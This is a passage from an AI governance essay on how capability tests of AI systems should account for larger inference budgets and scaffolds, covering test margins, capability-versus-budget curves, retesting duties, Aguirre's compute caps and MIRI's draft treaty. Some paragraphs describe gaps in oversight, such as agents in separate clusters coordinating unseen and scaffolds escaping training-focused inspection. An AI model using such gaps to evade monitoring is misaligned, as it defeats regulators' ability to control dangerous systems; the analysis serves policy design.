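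If the measured gain from better systems is up to a factor of $g$, the test line should be the real threshold divided by $g$. For the eight-hour cybersecurity threshold and AISI's sevenfold gain, the test line would be about 69 minutes.

This margin would go stale if newer models gained more from large budgets. AISI estimated that time horizons measured with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that the recent trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If both rates continued, the gain after $t$ months would be

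$$g(t) = 7 \times 2^{0.6t/4.7}$$

After a year, $g$ would be about 20, and the test line would have to fall to 24 minutes. If the regulator left it at 69 minutes, a new model could barely pass the test and then reach 23 hours with the larger budget, nearly three times the threshold.

Other figures from AISI suggest slower growth. With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, while the most capable models' horizons rose sevenfold. A regulator should therefore remeasure $g$ for each generation instead of relying on the formula.

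The choice of experiment matters even more. METR ran its 2024 experiment partly to learn how large a margin should be, and its improvements to the agent added 8 percentage points. With a threshold of 50%, a margin of that size would put the test line at 42%. A margin based on the 36-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 would put it at 14%. METR also warned that dangerous tasks might leave more room for improvement than the tasks it used, because OpenAI had probably not trained its models for the dangerous ones.

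A large margin also stops models that would never have crossed the real limit. With a test limit of 69 minutes, a model that scores 90 minutes fails, even if better systems could only triple its horizon to four and a half hours. Gains differ so much between kinds of work that a single margin would be too small for some and needlessly strict for others.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit training compute to $10^{24}$ operations, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. MIRI's researchers chose this limit partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. In the conference version of the paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last about two years. This is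 one reason the treaty would also restrict research on better training methods and let its technical body change the limit.

### Reporting a curve instead of a score

A test at one compute budget can't show whether more compute would have helped. AISI now evaluates leading models at several budgets and recommends that testers publish the whole curve of capability against budget. ARC Prize similarly publishes results from two harnesses. For a rule that sets a capability threshold, the most useful point on the curve is the budget at which the system crosses it. A regulator could compare that budget with what operators can afford, and update the comparison without new tests when token prices fall.

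A tester can use one set of runs to estimate performance at several budgets. In its 2024 experiment, METR gave agents one generous budget without telling them its size, then calculated how many would have succeeded within smaller limits. This method may understate performance at small budgets, because an agent told its limit might have planned its work differently.

Most of the cost comes from the largest budgets. According to AISI, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At the highest cost per token in AISI's cybersecurity tests, a billion tokens would cost about \$1,200. Three runs on each of 100 week-long tasks would cost at least \$360,000, which a government could afford but many independent testers could not.

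If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound. AISI wants to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs but calls this an open question. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Until such methods exist, a regulator should extrapolate only from a curve that has flattened.

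Showing that a curve is flat takes many tasks. If doubling the budget produces no new successes on 100 tasks, the true gain could still be as high as 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If that gain continued for ten more doublings, or about 1,000 times the budget, the score would rise by 30 points. With no new successes on 1,000 tasks, the same calculation would limit the total rise to 3 points.

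The scaffold may also cause a plateau, as it may have when models in McFadyen and colleagues' study kept repeating their answers. A plateau can be temporary, as when Nvidia's olympiad system improved one of its solutions after a long stall.

### Retesting after a change

Test results can go out of date even if the weights don't change. Under the Code, a developer must update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include extra tools, more inference compute and changes in the systems that use the model. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must complete a new assessment before releasing it. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

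A company that updates its scaffold every week can't spend four weeks testing each version, and it may not know which updates matter until it has tested them. Either of the two settings that OpenAI changed for ARC-AGI-3 might have looked minor beforehand. A short standard test after each update would catch some large jumps. The Code already provides for lighter tests at trigger points, which a developer can define by inference compute or access to tools.

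The Code's duties fall on model developers. A rule that covered every system would have to involve other people, some of whom know very little about what the system does.

| Change to the system | Who could report it | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| A developer adds tools or raises the budget in its own product | The developer | Whether the change matters, until it runs new tests |
| A customer builds a scaffold around a model on the developer's computers | The customer, or the developer from its records of calls | The developer may not see the customer's other tools or models |
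| An operator runs downloaded weights on rented chips | The operator, or the cloud company | The cloud company may know how much computing the operator uses but not why |
| An operator runs downloaded weights on its own chips | Only the operator | A regulator may not know that the system exists |

Drug regulators face a similar problem, because some side effects appear only after approval. Ansari looks to the monitoring of drug safety, financial transactions and aviation safety for lessons on governing inference.

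Downloadable weights are the hardest case. The Code lists public forums and software repositories as places for developers to watch, so a developer might learn of a powerful new scaffold soon after someone publishes it. But the developer couldn't recall copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. In the notes to their draft treaty, MIRI's researchers accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights that are already public. A regulator would therefore need a larger margin for a model whose weights will be published than for one that stays on the developer's own computers.

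Growth in inference may somewhat reduce this problem. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a summary of Ord's paper, suggests that rapid growth in the computing used to run models would make open weights somewhat less important. Someone who downloads weights for free still has to pay for the chips to run them.

### Aguirre's cap on running speed

Limits on inference compute would apply even to systems that no one had tested. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes caps on both training and running AI. The caps would start at $10^{27}$ operations for the total compute behind any AI output and $10^{20}$ operations per second for the rate, which corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies would have to report models above $10^{25}$ operations or $10^{18}$ operations per second.

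The essay's *Appendixes* define the total by tracing every computation that could have changed the output. This includes the training of each model involved and any earlier model's output that went into it, back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. The rate is the compute added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. Both measures apply to whole systems, so 10,000 agents working on one answer would count together. Chips could enforce the caps by connecting only to approved chips, or by stopping after a licensed amount of computation until an authority renewed the licence.

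The speed cap is too high to stop the largest systems that operators have described. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort produced 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours, or about 410,000 per second. If the model needed $10^{12}$ operations per token, roughly what a model with 500 billion active parameters would need, the agents used about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. Multiplying that by ten, to allow for the text they read and for idle chip capacity, still gives less than a twentieth of the cap. The cap on total compute might still have applied, because it counts training. Aguirre acknowledges that his caps might allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and he intends them mainly to prevent runaway superintelligence.

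If the speed cap were much lower, a system that exceeded it would be harder to tell apart from ordinary use. A popular chatbot may need enormous computing power to serve all its users, but their conversations don't contribute to a single output. From outside, a data centre with a million separate users can look much like one with a million cooperating agents, so an inspector would need to know which computations feed into which results. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that such regulation would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because the regulator would have to learn something about what the compute was for.

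Aguirre argues that oversight could rely on usage data from the chips, without access to customers' data or models. Restricting which chips may connect would limit the size of each cluster. But agents in different clusters can cooperate by exchanging short messages over the ordinary internet, and usage data alone probably couldn't reveal this.

Any fixed cap would also weaken as systems came to need less compute for the same performance. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a system that now needs 100 times the permitted speed would fit under the cap in about five years. The authority could lower the cap, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips. The tools for this are immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most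 proposed hardware controls target training and that nobody has produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

### Inference in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty sets no cap on inference. It would move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor its use, mainly to detect prohibited training. The treaty's technical body could also require slow connections between chips, which would let operators run existing models but make large training runs impractical with current methods.

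A scaffold could still put an operator in breach of the treaty. Article I prohibits superintelligence "by any means", and the treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But its definition of the methods used to create leading models leaves out anything that doesn't change the weights, such as prompting. An operator could therefore break Article I without exceeding any limit on training, and inspectors looking for training might not notice.

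MIRI's researchers focused on training because they think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for running them to advance superintelligence substantially. The mathematical results of 2026 make that judgment less secure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, rules would have to cover both training and inference, which "would require more invasive measures".

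Small data centres would be a particular problem. MIRI's researchers think inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. A cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about \$500,000 in 2025, could produce about 137 million tokens a day if it ran at a tenth of its peak speed with a model that needs $10^{12}$ operations per token. That is more than AISI allows for two attempts at a cybersecurity task. An effort the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work would take about 260 such clusters. The treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so using these clusters together outside declared facilities would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover that they were connected.

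### Weight-level tests as a first filter

The cost of full system tests is a good reason to keep weight-level tests, provided that a low score doesn't count as proof of safety. Suppose developers produce 1,000 models a year, a weight-level test costs \$1,000 and a full system test costs \$500,000. Full tests of every model would cost \$500 million. Weight-level tests of every model, followed by full tests of 50 chosen by their scores, would cost \$26 million.

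Checks on a model's weights can also come earlier. A regulator can count planned training compute before the weights exist and run a standard test before anyone deploys them. MIRI's researchers would rather limit capabilities than compute, but they note that no one can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training. Early checks matter most for downloadable weights, since later ones may come too late.

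Weights are also easier to locate than systems, at least until a developer publishes them. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the Code calls for developers to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights. A scaffold is ordinary software that anyone can copy or rewrite, so a regulator's register of scaffolds would soon be out of date.

The filter fails when a model with a low first score gains unusually much from a larger system. The Code is open to this failure because it reduces some duties for models that score no higher than an approved model on lightweight benchmarks. To qualify, the developer must also know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk, but two models with equal scores at a small budget may improve very differently as the budget grows. Comparing them at two budgets would reveal some of these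 differences.

The first test should also include basic tools. If the pass mark on the chart-reading test Chartography had been 50%, Claude Opus 5 would have failed without tools and passed easily with an image cropper and standard software. These tools add little to the cost of a test.
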